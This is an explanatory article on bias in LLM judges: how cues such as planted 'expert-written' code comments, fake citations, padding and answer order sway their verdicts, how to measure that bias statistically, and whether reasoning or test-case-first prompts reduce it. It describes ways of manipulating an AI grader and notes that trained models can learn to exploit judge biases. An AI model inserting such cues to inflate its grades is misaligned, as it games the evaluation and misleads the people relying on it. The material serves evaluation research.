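# Whether asking an LLM judge to reason carefully or write test cases before scoring reduces evaluation bias

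## What an LLM judge does and how its grades go wrong

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text, like the ones behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM judge is a model used to score an answer, an essay or a piece of code, or to pick the better of two answers. Developers use LLM judges mainly because the alternatives are slow or narrow. Human graders are expensive and get tired. Older automatic measures count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, which is a poor way to grade responses to open-ended questions. Tests can show whether a program works, but somebody has to write them. An LLM judge can work from the question and the answer alone, and early results made LLM judges look trustworthy. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4's choices between two chatbot answers matched those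 of human experts 85% of the time, excluding ties, while the experts matched one another 81% of the time.

Benchmarks and public leaderboards now use LLM judges to rank models. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of LLM judges in software engineering; most of them graded generated code, and others graded patches, code summaries or bug reports. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes growing interest in using LLM judges to mark students' assignments. Judges also supply rewards for training other models (*Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024). A bias does more damage in training than in a single grade, because the new model can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates.

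Under He and colleagues' definition, a judge receives the type of evaluation, the criteria (such as correctness or readability), the item to grade, and optionally a reference, such as a known correct solution. It returns a result and may add an explanation and suggestions for improvement.

An LLM judge usually grades answers pointwise or pairwise. In pointwise grading, it scores one answer alone from 1 to 10, or marks it "correct" or "incorrect". In pairwise grading, it chooses between two answers, often with the option of a tie. A judge can also rank a longer list. Pairwise grading can pick up small differences that separate scores miss, but the work of comparing every pair grows quickly, because 100 answers make 4,950 pairs. It can also force the judge to choose between answers of similar quality, and those choices are easily swayed.

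### Error, noise and bias

Suppose that the task is to return the largest number in a list, and that someone submits this Python function:

```
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The function works for most lists, but it starts from zero, so it returns 0 for a list containing only −3 and −1. The right verdict is therefore "incorrect". A judge can go wrong on it in three ways.

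It may overlook the negative numbers and approve the function. That is an error, a wrong verdict reached without any outside influence. Zheng and colleagues give a real case from arithmetic, in which GPT-4 compared two answers to a question about the price of some books. It endorsed a total of $295, although it found the correct total of $280 when they gave it the question by itself.

The judge's verdicts may also be noisy, so that it approves the function on one run and rejects it on the next with nothing changed in between. A language model usually picks its words partly by chance, and some variation remains even when developers turn that randomness off. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to judge the same two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on that question. On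 one reasoning question, the most common verdict appeared in only 44% of the runs. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so part of this variation may be an effect of order rather than noise.

Adding the comment "# Correct code, written by an expert developer" above the function doesn't change how the program behaves. If the judge tends to reject the function without the comment and approve it with the comment, the judge has a bias, which is a systematic change in verdicts caused by a cue. A cue is any feature that should not affect the grade. The function without the comment is the uncued item, and the function with it is the cued item. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on 2,000 human-written programs already known to be right or wrong, using comments that claimed correctness or expert authorship.

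One changed verdict is weak evidence of bias, because noise could have produced it. Bias shows up over many items or many runs. Asking the judge repeatedly and taking the majority verdict reduces noise but may not reduce bias, because if the comment usually leads the judge to approve, the majority verdict will be approval too.

A more accurate judge can be just as biased as a less accurate one, or more so, if bias is measured by how much a cue changes the judge's accuracy. In experiments by Moon and colleagues, GPT-4o graded programs without biasing cues more accurately than the smaller GPT-4o-mini in all five programming languages. Yet comments that misdescribed what the code did changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 percentage points on average, against 16.1 for GPT-4o-mini. Comments calling the programmer a beginner affected GPT-4o-mini more, so stronger judges are not always more biased.

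More capable judges do seem less affected by answer order. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the more accurate of the eight judges changed fewer verdicts when the two answers swapped places, though MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts. Resisting one misleading cue also doesn't mean a judge will resist another. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on answer pairs from a single collection of factual questions. It chose the correct answer in 99.0% of pairs when the wrong answer merely sounded confident, but in 78.8% when the wrong answer contained invented citations and scholarly jargon.

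### The main cues

The order of the answers affects pairwise grading. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two answers about business etiquette in Japan in both orders, it preferred the first answer each time and described it as more detailed. Length also affects grades when the extra words add nothing. To test this, the same team padded answers by rephrasing the items of a numbered list and placing the copies before the originals. To test the effect of formatting, Yin and colleagues added typeset equations and step headings to wrong mathematical solutions and left the correct ones in plain text.

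Claimed authority can be a fake citation or an unsupported statement, such as "A mathematics expert validated this response thoroughly", which Hwang and colleagues inserted into wrong solutions. They also tested appeals to majority opinion, with "Approximately 93% of people agree with this mathematical solution", and emotional appeals, with sentences that flattered the judge or described difficult circumstances. Examples of self-praise are the "correct code" comment and the long self-justifying note that *Bias in the Loop* (2026) attaches to one of two identical programs.

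The judge's own style is the hardest of these cues to isolate, because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) found in *G-Eval* that GPT-4 gave higher average scores to summaries by the related model GPT-3.5 than to human-written ones, even where human graders preferred the human summaries. That looks like favouritism, though the human graders agreed very little with one another.

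Whether a feature counts as a cue depends on what the grade is meant to measure. Clear formatting may deserve credit in an essay, and a genuine citation is evidence for a claim. Much of the research therefore uses mathematics, code and factual questions, where correctness does not depend on presentation.

### Five ways to prompt the same judge

One remedy that needs no new model is to change the prompt. The table shows five prompts for judging the function above, with the boastful comment added at the top. The right-hand column gives the output a designer would hope for, not real model output.

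| Prompt | Instruction, in short | Hoped-for output |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Reply "correct" or "incorrect". | Incorrect. |
| Reasoning prompt | Work through the code in writing, then give a verdict. | `best` starts at 0 and only ever rises, so a list of negative numbers returns 0. Incorrect. |
| Test cases first | From the task alone, write inputs and expected outputs. Then trace the code on each and give a verdict. | [2, 7, 5] should give 7, and does. [−3, −1] should give −1, but gives 0. Incorrect. |
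| Counter-prompt | Comments may claim expertise or correctness. Ignore them and grade the code. | Incorrect. |
| Self-review | Here is your first verdict. Did anything other than the code's behaviour influence it? Revise it if so. | First verdict: correct. Review: it leaned on the comment, and the code fails on negative numbers. Revised verdict: incorrect. |

The verdict-only prompt takes the least compute and serves as a baseline. Its weakness is that the judge gives its verdict on the comment without writing anything first. Asking for an explanation afterwards does not fix this. As Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) explain in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, the model writes from left to right, so a verdict cannot rest on reasons that come after it. *xFinder* (2024) contains a typical prompt that puts the verdict before the explanation, with "correct" or "incorrect" on the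 first line and a brief justification below.

A reasoning prompt reverses the order, so the judge has to examine the logic before it decides and can base its verdict on what it found. In the version that Moon and colleagues use, the judge reads the task, analyses the code and reasons through it, perhaps simulating parts or considering edge cases, before giving its judgment. A stricter version has the judge solve the problem itself first. *JudgeBench* (2024) includes both a "vanilla" judge that states a preference without explanation and a judge that writes its own reference answer before it analyses the two candidates. However, the judge usually sees the cue while it reasons, and may reason towards the verdict that the cue suggests.

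Writing test cases first partly addresses that worry. A test case is an input and the output a correct program should give for it. Moon and colleagues split the work into two calls to the same model. In the first, the model is given only the task description and writes at least three test cases, covering ordinary, boundary and unusual inputs. In the second, it is given the code and the test cases and predicts what the code would do on each by reading it, without running it. The comment cannot influence the choice of tests, because the model has not yet been shown it, but it can still influence the predictions. The tests may also be wrong or leave out negative numbers.

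A counter-prompt warns the judge about a biasing cue before the verdict. Yin and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned about such biases but don't use that knowledge unless something brings it up, so a warning might be enough. Such warnings are also common in ordinary judge prompts. The standard pairwise prompt of Zheng and colleagues instructs the judge to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names, and to give a short explanation before its verdict. A "baseline" in this research therefore often includes more than a request for a verdict.

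In self-review, the judge is warned about bias after its first verdict, checks that verdict for signs of bias, and then decides again. Earlier researchers had argued that language models cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Yin and colleagues reply that a bias is a preference, not a reasoning error, so the model already has the knowledge it needs for a fair verdict. That seems plausible when the model would immediately recognise that an answer is wrong. It is less convincing for the function above. A judge that dismisses the comment no longer has a bad reason to approve the code, but it still has to notice the negative numbers without help from a counter-prompt or a self-review.

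### History

Researchers began using ChatGPT and GPT-4 as general graders of text in early 2023. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (March 2023) was among the first papers on using it to grade natural language generation (NLG). That same month, Liu and colleagues had the model write its own evaluation steps before scoring. In May, Wang and colleagues moved the explanation ahead of the scores to counter order bias. In June, Zheng and colleagues popularised the name "LLM-as-a-judge" and had the judge solve mathematical questions before grading them. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, October 2023) found that ChatGPT's ratings generally agreed better with human ratings when it explained them, whether the explanation came before or after the score, which the left-to-right argument alone cannot account for. These papers judged reasoning mainly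 by whether it brought grades closer to human opinion or to the right answer. Ye and colleagues' 2024 catalogue of 12 biases shifted attention to whether the verdict stayed the same after they altered an answer or its prompt.

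## Measuring the bias before trying to remove it

To tell whether a remedy reduced a bias, you have to measure the bias before and after, in the same way and on the same items. The usual method is a paired test. The judge grades every item twice, first without the cue suspected of causing the bias and then with it, and the tester compares the two verdicts. Only the cue differs, so hard and easy items don't distort the comparison.

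A test for bias needs to add the cue to both correct and incorrect answers. Moon and colleagues took a correct and an incorrect program for each task, removed the original comments, and added each cue to both programs. When they added the comment "correct code" to C++ programs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet approved 81.8% of the correct ones, up from 65.2%, but rejected only 63.5% of the incorrect ones, down from 79.3%. Approvals rose by about 16 percentage points for both kinds of program. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 72.3% to 72.7%, because the gains on correct programs offset the losses on incorrect ones, so someone checking only overall accuracy would have missed the bias.

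*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies signal detection theory to models that accept or reject recommendations. It separates sensitivity, how well the judge tells flawed work from sound work, from the criterion, how much evidence of a problem the judge needs before it rejects. Sensitivity is the difference between the rejection rates for wrong and right answers, after converting each rate to standard normal units. The comment shifted Claude 3.5 Sonnet's criterion but hardly changed its sensitivity, which was 1.21 without the comment and 1.25 with it. A remedy can also shift the criterion by making the judge stricter. The judge then approves fewer wrong answers but rejects more right ones, so a drop in wrong approvals doesn't by itself show that the remedy worked.

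A control cue also helps, because any added text might change some verdicts. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that inspect the record of an AI agent's work, and compared notes about the verdict with a meaningless note of the same length. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as the meaningless one, while notes that made a confident claim had a much larger effect. On four of five datasets, notes claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming success.

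### Four measures

Four measures are common in this research. In the formulas below, n is the number of items and "moved" means verdicts that changed when the tester added the cue.

```
shift           = 100 × (cued approvals − uncued approvals) / n
flip rate       = 100 × (moved to approval + moved away) / n
robustness rate = 100 − flip rate
mean absolute deviation
                = average of |cued accuracy − uncued accuracy|
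                  over several cues, languages or models
```

The shift in approval rate is the most direct measure of bias because it has a direction, but opposite changes cancel. If a cue moves 20 of 100 verdicts to approval and another 20 to rejection, the shift is zero even though 40 verdicts changed. Changes on right and wrong answers can also cancel, so testers should calculate the shift separately for each. In pairwise grading, the equivalent is the change in how often the judge prefers the answer with the cue.

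The flip rate counts those 40 changes but doesn't measure their direction. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), which studies judges that look for bias in passages of text, counts the verdicts that changed from "no bias" to a finding of bias and those that changed the other way. It then tests whether the two counts differ by more than chance would explain. The flip rate also includes verdicts that would have changed without any cue. The term has no standard definition, and Yagubyan uses it for the share of runs that disagree with the judge's most common verdict. A judge that departs from its usual verdict in 10% of runs has a flip rate of 10% by that definition, but two runs picked at random will disagree 18% of the time.

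The robustness rate is 100% minus the flip rate, so it has the same weaknesses. It also tends to sound reassuring, even though a rate of 90% means that one verdict in ten changed.

Moon and colleagues use the mean absolute deviation to compare models and cues. Taking absolute values stops opposite effects from cancelling, but it doesn't show which way the judges moved. Inserting an unused function into the programs gave a deviation of 3.1 points with no clear direction. Renaming the variables gave 4.3 points, and in 80% of cases it pushed the judges towards approval. The two figures are similar, but only renaming has a consistent effect that someone could exploit. An average over several cues can also fall when one large bias shrinks, even if a smaller one grows. The measure can't be negative, so noise alone makes it positive. With 200 items and a judge that changes 10% of its verdicts at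 random, the expected deviation is about 1.8 points even if the cue has no effect.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge grades 200 wrong answers, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a prompt that contains some remedy.

| | Uncued approvals | Cued approvals | Moved to approval | Moved away | Shift | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 60 | 82 | 30 | 8 | 11 points | 19% |
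| With the remedy | 48 | 62 | 22 | 8 | 7 points | 15% |

The measured shift has fallen from 11 points to 7, a drop of more than a third. To judge whether the drop could be chance, we need the standard error, the typical distance between a measured shift and the one that a very large set of similar answers would give. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating it from the differences on each item. An answer scores +1 if its verdict moved to approval, −1 if it moved away and 0 if it stayed. With the ordinary prompt, the average score is 0.11 and the average squared score is 38/200, or 0.19, so the variance is 0.19 − 0.11², about 0.178. Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives 0.030, a standard error of 3.0 points. Treating the cued and uncued verdicts as unrelated samples would have given 4.8 points, because that calculation doesn't account for the same answers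 appearing in both.

The 95% confidence interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from about 5 to 17 points for the ordinary prompt. With the remedy, the standard error is 2.7 points and the interval runs from about 2 to 12, so the judge is still biased. The split between the 22 verdicts that moved to approval and the 8 that moved away supports the same conclusion, because a split at least this uneven would occur only 1.6% of the time if both directions were equally likely.

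The improvement is much less certain than the bias. If the errors in the two shifts are independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of 3.0² + 2.7², or 4.0 points. The 4-point improvement is therefore no larger than its standard error, and its interval runs from −4 to 12. If the remedy had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would still occur about a third of the time.

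That calculation overstates the uncertainty if the two prompts tend to go wrong on the same answers, as they probably do. The bootstrap gives a better interval by resampling the shared items. The tester draws 200 answers at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keeps all four verdicts on each answer together. The tester then recalculates both shifts and their difference on this new set, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

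The result depends on which answers flipped, and readers can't tell that from totals like those in the table. Suppose 16 of the 22 answers that moved to approval under the remedy, and 5 of the 8 that moved away from approval, had moved the same way under the ordinary prompt. The interval would then run from about −1 to 9 points, which still includes zero. If every answer that flipped under the remedy had flipped the same way under the ordinary prompt, the interval would run from about 1 to 7, which is fair evidence of a real improvement.

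A tester would need about 1,600 wrong answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point improvement if the errors were independent, or about 630 with the partial overlap just described. Many of the differences between prompts in this literature are about 4 points, and many of the test sets are smaller than this.

Testers often make several cued versions of one answer, and those versions are not independent evidence. The software library *evalci* (2026) therefore resamples whole groups of related items. Miller found that correcting for grouping made standard errors up to three times bigger on a reading test whose questions came in groups. Testers also tend to compare several prompts at once, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired method to any number of systems graded on the same items.

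In the table, uncued approvals also fell from 60 to 48, so the remedy made the judge reject more wrong answers even when no cue was present. That may well be useful, but it is a change in uncued accuracy or strictness rather than a reduction in bias. Distinguishing greater accuracy from greater strictness would require testing the judge on right answers too.

### Why the judge has to grade the same prompt again

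Some of the 38 flips under the ordinary prompt might have happened without the cue. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) fixed the versions of four judges, turned off sampling randomness and ran each comparison ten times. Even then, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, and the least stable combination of judge and benchmark reached 9.7%. The rate of chance flips depends on the judge, so a tester has to measure it for the judge in use.

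CALM, a test battery that Ye and colleagues published in 2024, covers 12 biases. For most of them, the judge chooses between a better and a worse answer. The tests use cues such as answer order, padding, fake citations and claimed majorities, as well as answers rewritten in an emotional tone. As a built-in check, the judge also grades the unchanged prompt a second time. The consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same.

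The comparison changes how to read some of the 2024 results. GPT-4-Turbo had a robustness rate of 85.5% when a note mentioned the supposed identity of an answer's author, such as "refugee", and a consistency rate of 85.6% on the same kind of question without a note. It therefore changed about one verdict in seven whether or not a note was added. ChatGPT, however, did react to answer order. It kept only 56.6% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, against 90.6% when the question was repeated unchanged.

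*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) turned this comparison into a single measure, called the excess. It is the consistency rate minus the robustness rate, which equals the share of verdicts that change when the cue is added minus the share that change when the test is simply repeated. The excess underestimates the cue's effect. Suppose a judge changes 10 of 100 verdicts by chance and a cue would change 20. Chance reverses about 2 of those 20 and changes about 8 of the other 80, so the tester sees 26 changes. Subtracting the 10 chance changes gives an excess of 16, compared with a true effect of 20.

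The undercount can be far worse for a judge that is close to undecided. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, worked out the relation while studying whether medical AI agents change their decisions when the patient's description changes. For a yes-or-no decision on one item,

```
expected flip rate = average chance flip rate of the two versions + d²
```

where d is the change in the probability of a "yes". Take an answer that a judge approves 40% of the time uncued and 60% of the time cued. Two uncued runs disagree 48% of the time, and an uncued and a cued run disagree 52% of the time. A 20-point shift therefore adds only 4 points to the flip rate. A flip rate no higher than chance is thus poor evidence of fairness.

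Both CALM and Lukassen and colleagues measure chance flips only on the uncued version, which can produce a negative excess. If the cue raises the probability of approval from 60% to 90%, the judge becomes more consistent as well as more biased. Two uncued runs disagree 48% of the time, but an uncued and a cued run disagree only 42% of the time, so the excess is −6 points. The shift avoids this problem because it is the 30-point rise in approval. This is a good reason to report the shift next to the excess, and to repeat both versions when the judge is unstable.

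The number of repetitions needed depends on the purpose. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge. Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed 11 runs, on average, to match the majority of 50 runs with 95% probability. When estimating an average, the benefit of extra runs falls quickly. In an example from Miller where question difficulty is evenly spread, a second run removes a third of the variance, six runs remove five-ninths, and no number of runs can remove more than two-thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions, and only adding questions will reduce it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons of models, noise between runs usually exceeds noise from the choice of questions. If that holds for judges too, a few repetitions are an easy way to get a more precise answer.

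### Twelve tests on judges from 2024 and 2026

Lukassen and colleagues tested whether typed decision models share the biases of LLM judges. These models return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text, which makes them cheap to run. The researchers compared eight of them with two LLM judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They tested for nine of CALM's biases and ran three additional tests. Each judge graded 972 original prompts twice and 13,251 altered prompts once.

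In eleven of the twelve tests, the verdict should stay the same, so a changed verdict is an error. In the other test, the researchers replaced the better answer's reasoning with nonsense, so an unchanged verdict is an error. Averaged over all twelve tests, the median 2026 LLM judge made 9.7 errors per 100 verdicts beyond those expected by chance, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o, 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 11.5 for the median typed decision model.

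By robustness rate, the median typed decision model looked more robust than the median 2026 LLM judge in eight of eleven tests. By excess, which subtracts chance flips, it looked more robust in only three. Most typed decision models almost never change a verdict by chance, which had raised their robustness rates.

Surprisingly, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, has a lower average than four of the five 2026 judges. The average hides that the newer judges are much less affected by the order of the answers but penalize citations and padding more. Swapping the answers changed 21 of 100 verdicts beyond chance for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for any of the 2026 judges. Adding an invented citation to the better answer changed 14 verdicts for GPT-4o and between 26 and 35 for the newer judges, whose verdicts shifted against the cited answer. Padding the better answer had a similar effect.

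The number of biases a judge has depends on how large an effect must be to count as one. Statistical significance is too weak a requirement for a consistent judge, because even a handful of changed verdicts can be significant. Of 88 combinations of a typed decision model and a test, 81 had a significant excess. Lukassen and colleagues therefore count an effect as a bias only if its whole 95% interval lies above a margin of 5 in 100 verdicts. They also tried margins of 2 and 10.

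| Judge | Biases at a margin of 2 | At 5 | At 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 of 12 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Median 2026 LLM judge | 6 | 4 | 3 |

GPT-4o has more biases than the median 2026 judge at the lowest margin, the same number at the middle one and fewer at the highest. A claim that a remedy "removed three biases" is therefore hard to interpret without the margin, and a tester who sees the results first can pick a margin that supports the conclusion they want. The right margin depends on how the grades will be used. An effect of 2 in 100 may not matter in a rough comparison of two systems, but it could matter if the grades are used to train another model.

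### When the cue always sits on the wrong answer

Many test sets put the cue only on wrong answers, since that is where rewarding the cue leads to scoring errors. Higher accuracy on such a set doesn't show that a remedy removed the bias, because accuracy also goes up if the judge starts to penalise the cue.

In the extreme case, a judge ignores everything except the cue and always picks the answer without it. It scores 100% on this test set, but 0% if the tester moves the cue to the right answers.

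A milder version is more realistic. Suppose a judge picks the right answer in 80% of uncued pairs. After some remedy, it rejects the cued answer in a quarter of pairs, regardless of content, and judges the rest as before. Its accuracy is 25% + 0.75 × 80% = 85% when the cue is on the wrong answers, the same as a fair judge that is right 85% of the time. When the cue is on the right answers, the fair judge still scores 85%, but the biased judge drops to 60%.

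It helps to run the pairs without the cue as well. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85% when the cue is added to the wrong answers, that suggests the judge penalises the cue. This comparison can't reveal a penalty when the judge is already close to perfect, because accuracy has almost no room to rise. Lukassen and colleagues found both situations. The table gives the median accuracy of the five 2026 LLM judges.

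| Cue | Uncued | Cue on the worse answer | Cue on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 67% | 89% | 31% |
| Emotional tone | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| Padding | 97% | 98% | 85% |

The judge looks nearly flawless if emotional tone is added only to the worse answers, but it is wrong 70% of the time when the same tone is added to the better ones. Some of this reaction may be sound judgement, since the emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, and some of the invented citations were implausible enough to deserve suspicion. Whatever the cause, testing the tone only on the worse answers would have missed the reaction.

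This matters most for remedies that tell the judge what to be suspicious of, because a judge that over-applies the advice will appear unbiased. In the three new test sets of Yin and colleagues, the cue is always on the wrong answer and accuracy is the only measure. Pointwise grading has the same problem. If the 200 wrong answers in the worked example were the whole test, a remedy that made the judge reject every answer with the cue would cut cued approvals from 82 to 0. The judge would also reject every right answer with the cue, which the test would not show.

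## Asking the judge to reason before it scores

A reasoning prompt is an easy remedy to try first because it adds one instruction and no extra model calls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual advice, which is to have the judge write a detailed rationale before its verdict so that it relies less on the order of the answers. There are good reasons to expect this to work and to expect it to fail, but much of the research measures accuracy rather than bias.

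### How writing first could help or hurt

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. Any analysis the judge writes before its verdict therefore influences that verdict. The boastful comment in the `largest` function can still push the score up, but the judge's written finding that the code fails on negative numbers now pushes it down.

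Writing out its reasoning sometimes changes a judge's verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* that judges opened by naming one answer and then reasoned their way to the other on up to 5.5% of pairs, depending on the judge.

Their main result is that the way a tester reads a verdict given without reasoning can inflate the measured order bias. One quick way to read it is to check whether the model gives "A" or "B" the higher probability as its first token. But three of the five judges did not naturally begin with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, and on those pairs this method picked whichever answer was shown first. It overstated order bias in every condition. It changed the measured bias by 42 points, yet changed accuracy by less than one point in seven of ten conditions. A reasoning prompt compared with this baseline would therefore seem to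 remove a bias that mostly came from how the tester read the verdict.

Reasoning can also increase bias, because the judge may include the cue in its analysis. If it writes, "The author is experienced and the loop covers every case", the author's experience becomes one of the reasons for its verdict. Hwang and colleagues found that reasoning sometimes amplified the effect of persuasive text.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple call this rationalization bias in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026). They asked judges to compare a summary by an LLM with one by an older extraction program, and attached true labels, swapped labels or meaningless badges to the summaries. They argue that a list of criteria is not enough protection, because a judge that discusses accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency in turn can find a point in favour of the labelled summary under each heading.

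Their alternative has three steps. The judge first writes short notes on each criterion, citing passages from the source document, and may not edit them afterwards. It then scores the summaries from the notes alone, and finally adds up the scores to rank them. On 1,000 summaries, this method made verdicts and explanations markedly more stable when the labels changed. Locking the notes stops the judge from rewriting its evidence to fit a preference, but a label that is visible from the start can still influence which passages it cites. Removing the label before the first step, where possible, is safer.

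Reasoning also has a drawback unrelated to cues. A judge that scores from 1 to 10 gives some probability to each score, and the average weighted by those probabilities can separate two answers that would both get a 7. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that writing a rationale first concentrates the probability on fewer scores, which can make the grades worse. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, also found that reasoning adds little when the judge already has clear criteria.

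### Agreement with people and bias are separate results

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used the same five judges to test how a reasoning prompt affects agreement and bias. The baseline prompt already requested a verdict "with reasoning", while the reasoning prompt required an explicit step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The results may therefore understate the effect of the reasoning prompt compared with a verdict-only prompt.

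Soumik measured agreement with human verdicts, which could be ties, on 400 answer pairs from MT-Bench, the chatbot benchmark of Zheng and colleagues. A second test used 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better but the worse one has some superficial appeal. A third used 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, so a fair judge should call a tie. The length score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

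| Judge | Agreement on MT-Bench | Accuracy on LLMBar | Length score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% → 65.2% | 74.0% → 87.0% | −0.12 → +0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% → 65.4% | 73.4% → 76.4% | −0.04 → +0.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% → 66.0% | 66.5% → 70.5% | +0.44 → +0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% → 65.5% | 80.0% → 83.0% | +0.24 → +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% → 66.2% | 83.5% → 83.5% | +0.40 → +0.40 |

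On MT-Bench, only Claude improved by more than chance would explain. The reasoning prompt corrected 62 of its verdicts and made 33 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 7.3 points. After adjustment for the study's 20 comparisons, the gain was significant in a regression but not in a simpler paired test.

Much of Claude's improvement may simply be that it stopped calling a tie when one answer was better. People called 97 of the 400 pairs a tie. Claude called 98 ties with the baseline prompt but only 14 with the reasoning prompt. With reasoning, it therefore missed at least 83 of the human ties, so its gains must have come from pairs where people had a preference. The other judges called between 12 and 17 ties from the start, and reasoning brought Claude up to roughly their level of agreement. A judge that already calls few ties has less to gain from calling fewer.

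Soumik reports that reasoning was the best single strategy for Claude, GPT-4o and Llama on LLMBar, though only Claude's 13-point gain was significant. The paper suggests that reasoning helped Claude be less swayed by superficial appeal. However, the worse answer in LLMBar always has the appealing feature, so Claude may simply have started to penalise such features.

The bias scores are mixed. To test formatting, Soumik showed the judges the same content with headings and lists and as plain prose, in both orders. With the reasoning prompt, Claude's preference for the formatted version fell from 0.68 to 0.49, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 0.76 to 0.60. This is the study's best evidence that a reasoning prompt can reduce a bias, though much of the bias remained. With no ties, a score of 0.49 would mean choosing the formatted version about 75% of the time. Two human readers chose it 57% of the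 time on a sample of 30 pairs.

On length, by contrast, four of the five judges moved towards the longer answer, and GPT-4o went from almost neutral to clearly preferring it. Soumik suggests that a more elaborate prompt may lead the judge to see the longer answer as more thorough. That would fit the worry that reasoning turns cues such as length into reasons for a higher score, since a judge that checks for completeness step by step will find more to credit in a padded answer.

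None of these changes is certain. If the errors before and after were independent, GPT-4o's rise of 0.30 on 50 pairs could be as little as one and a half standard errors, and the falls in formatting bias are not much more certain. The usual advice is about answer order, but even with the baseline prompt, no judge scored above 0.04 for order bias when both answers were identical, so reasoning had almost no order bias to remove.

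### Judges that were already reasoning

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard tested code judges with a cue they called "chain-of-thought". They added a note saying that candidate A "provides detailed step-by-step reasoning before the final answer", while candidate B gives only a conclusion. This condition didn't change the code or ask the judge to reason.

The judge reasons in every condition of this experiment. The standard prompt tells it to write its own solution, compare both candidates with that solution, identify any mistakes and give its verdict after the explanation. Because there is no verdict-only condition, the results can show whether a cue still affects a judge that reasons first, but not whether reasoning reduced the cue's effect.

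Each of the 5,352 pairs contains one correct and one incorrect candidate, and the researchers showed every pair in both orders. The note always favoured the first candidate, A. The table gives accuracy without and with the note. The last column, calculated from those figures, shows how much more often the judge chose A.

| Judge and task | A is right | A is wrong | Shift towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
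| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, writing code | 61.0% → 73.8% | 44.3% → 31.7% | 12.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, repairing code | 67.4% → 79.0% | 49.3% → 32.6% | 14.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, writing tests | 62.4% → 75.0% | 38.0% → 24.0% | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, writing code | 67.5% → 74.4% | 75.4% → 69.8% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, repairing code | 74.4% → 82.9% | 79.8% → 71.4% | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, writing tests | 58.4% → 63.6% | 71.1% → 66.5% | 4.9 |

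The note raised accuracy when it favoured the right candidate and lowered it by about as much when it favoured the wrong one. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on the code-writing task, average accuracy over both orders only went from 52.6% to 52.7%. A tester who looked only at pairs where the note favoured the right candidate would have concluded that it improved the judge.

Both judges are small, and Qwen3-4B returned a usable verdict in only 44% of cases. The accuracy figures exclude the rest. For a larger GPT judge, the researchers tested the note only on the right candidate and report gains of 6.93, 8.43 and 5.21 points. These equal Qwen3-4B's gains on the three tasks to the second decimal, and the overall figures for the other notes also match. Two models would almost never match this closely by chance, so the GPT figures probably contain an error and shouldn't count as evidence. The result for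 small judges is consistent with that of Moon and colleagues, whose code judges were biased despite being prompted to reason.

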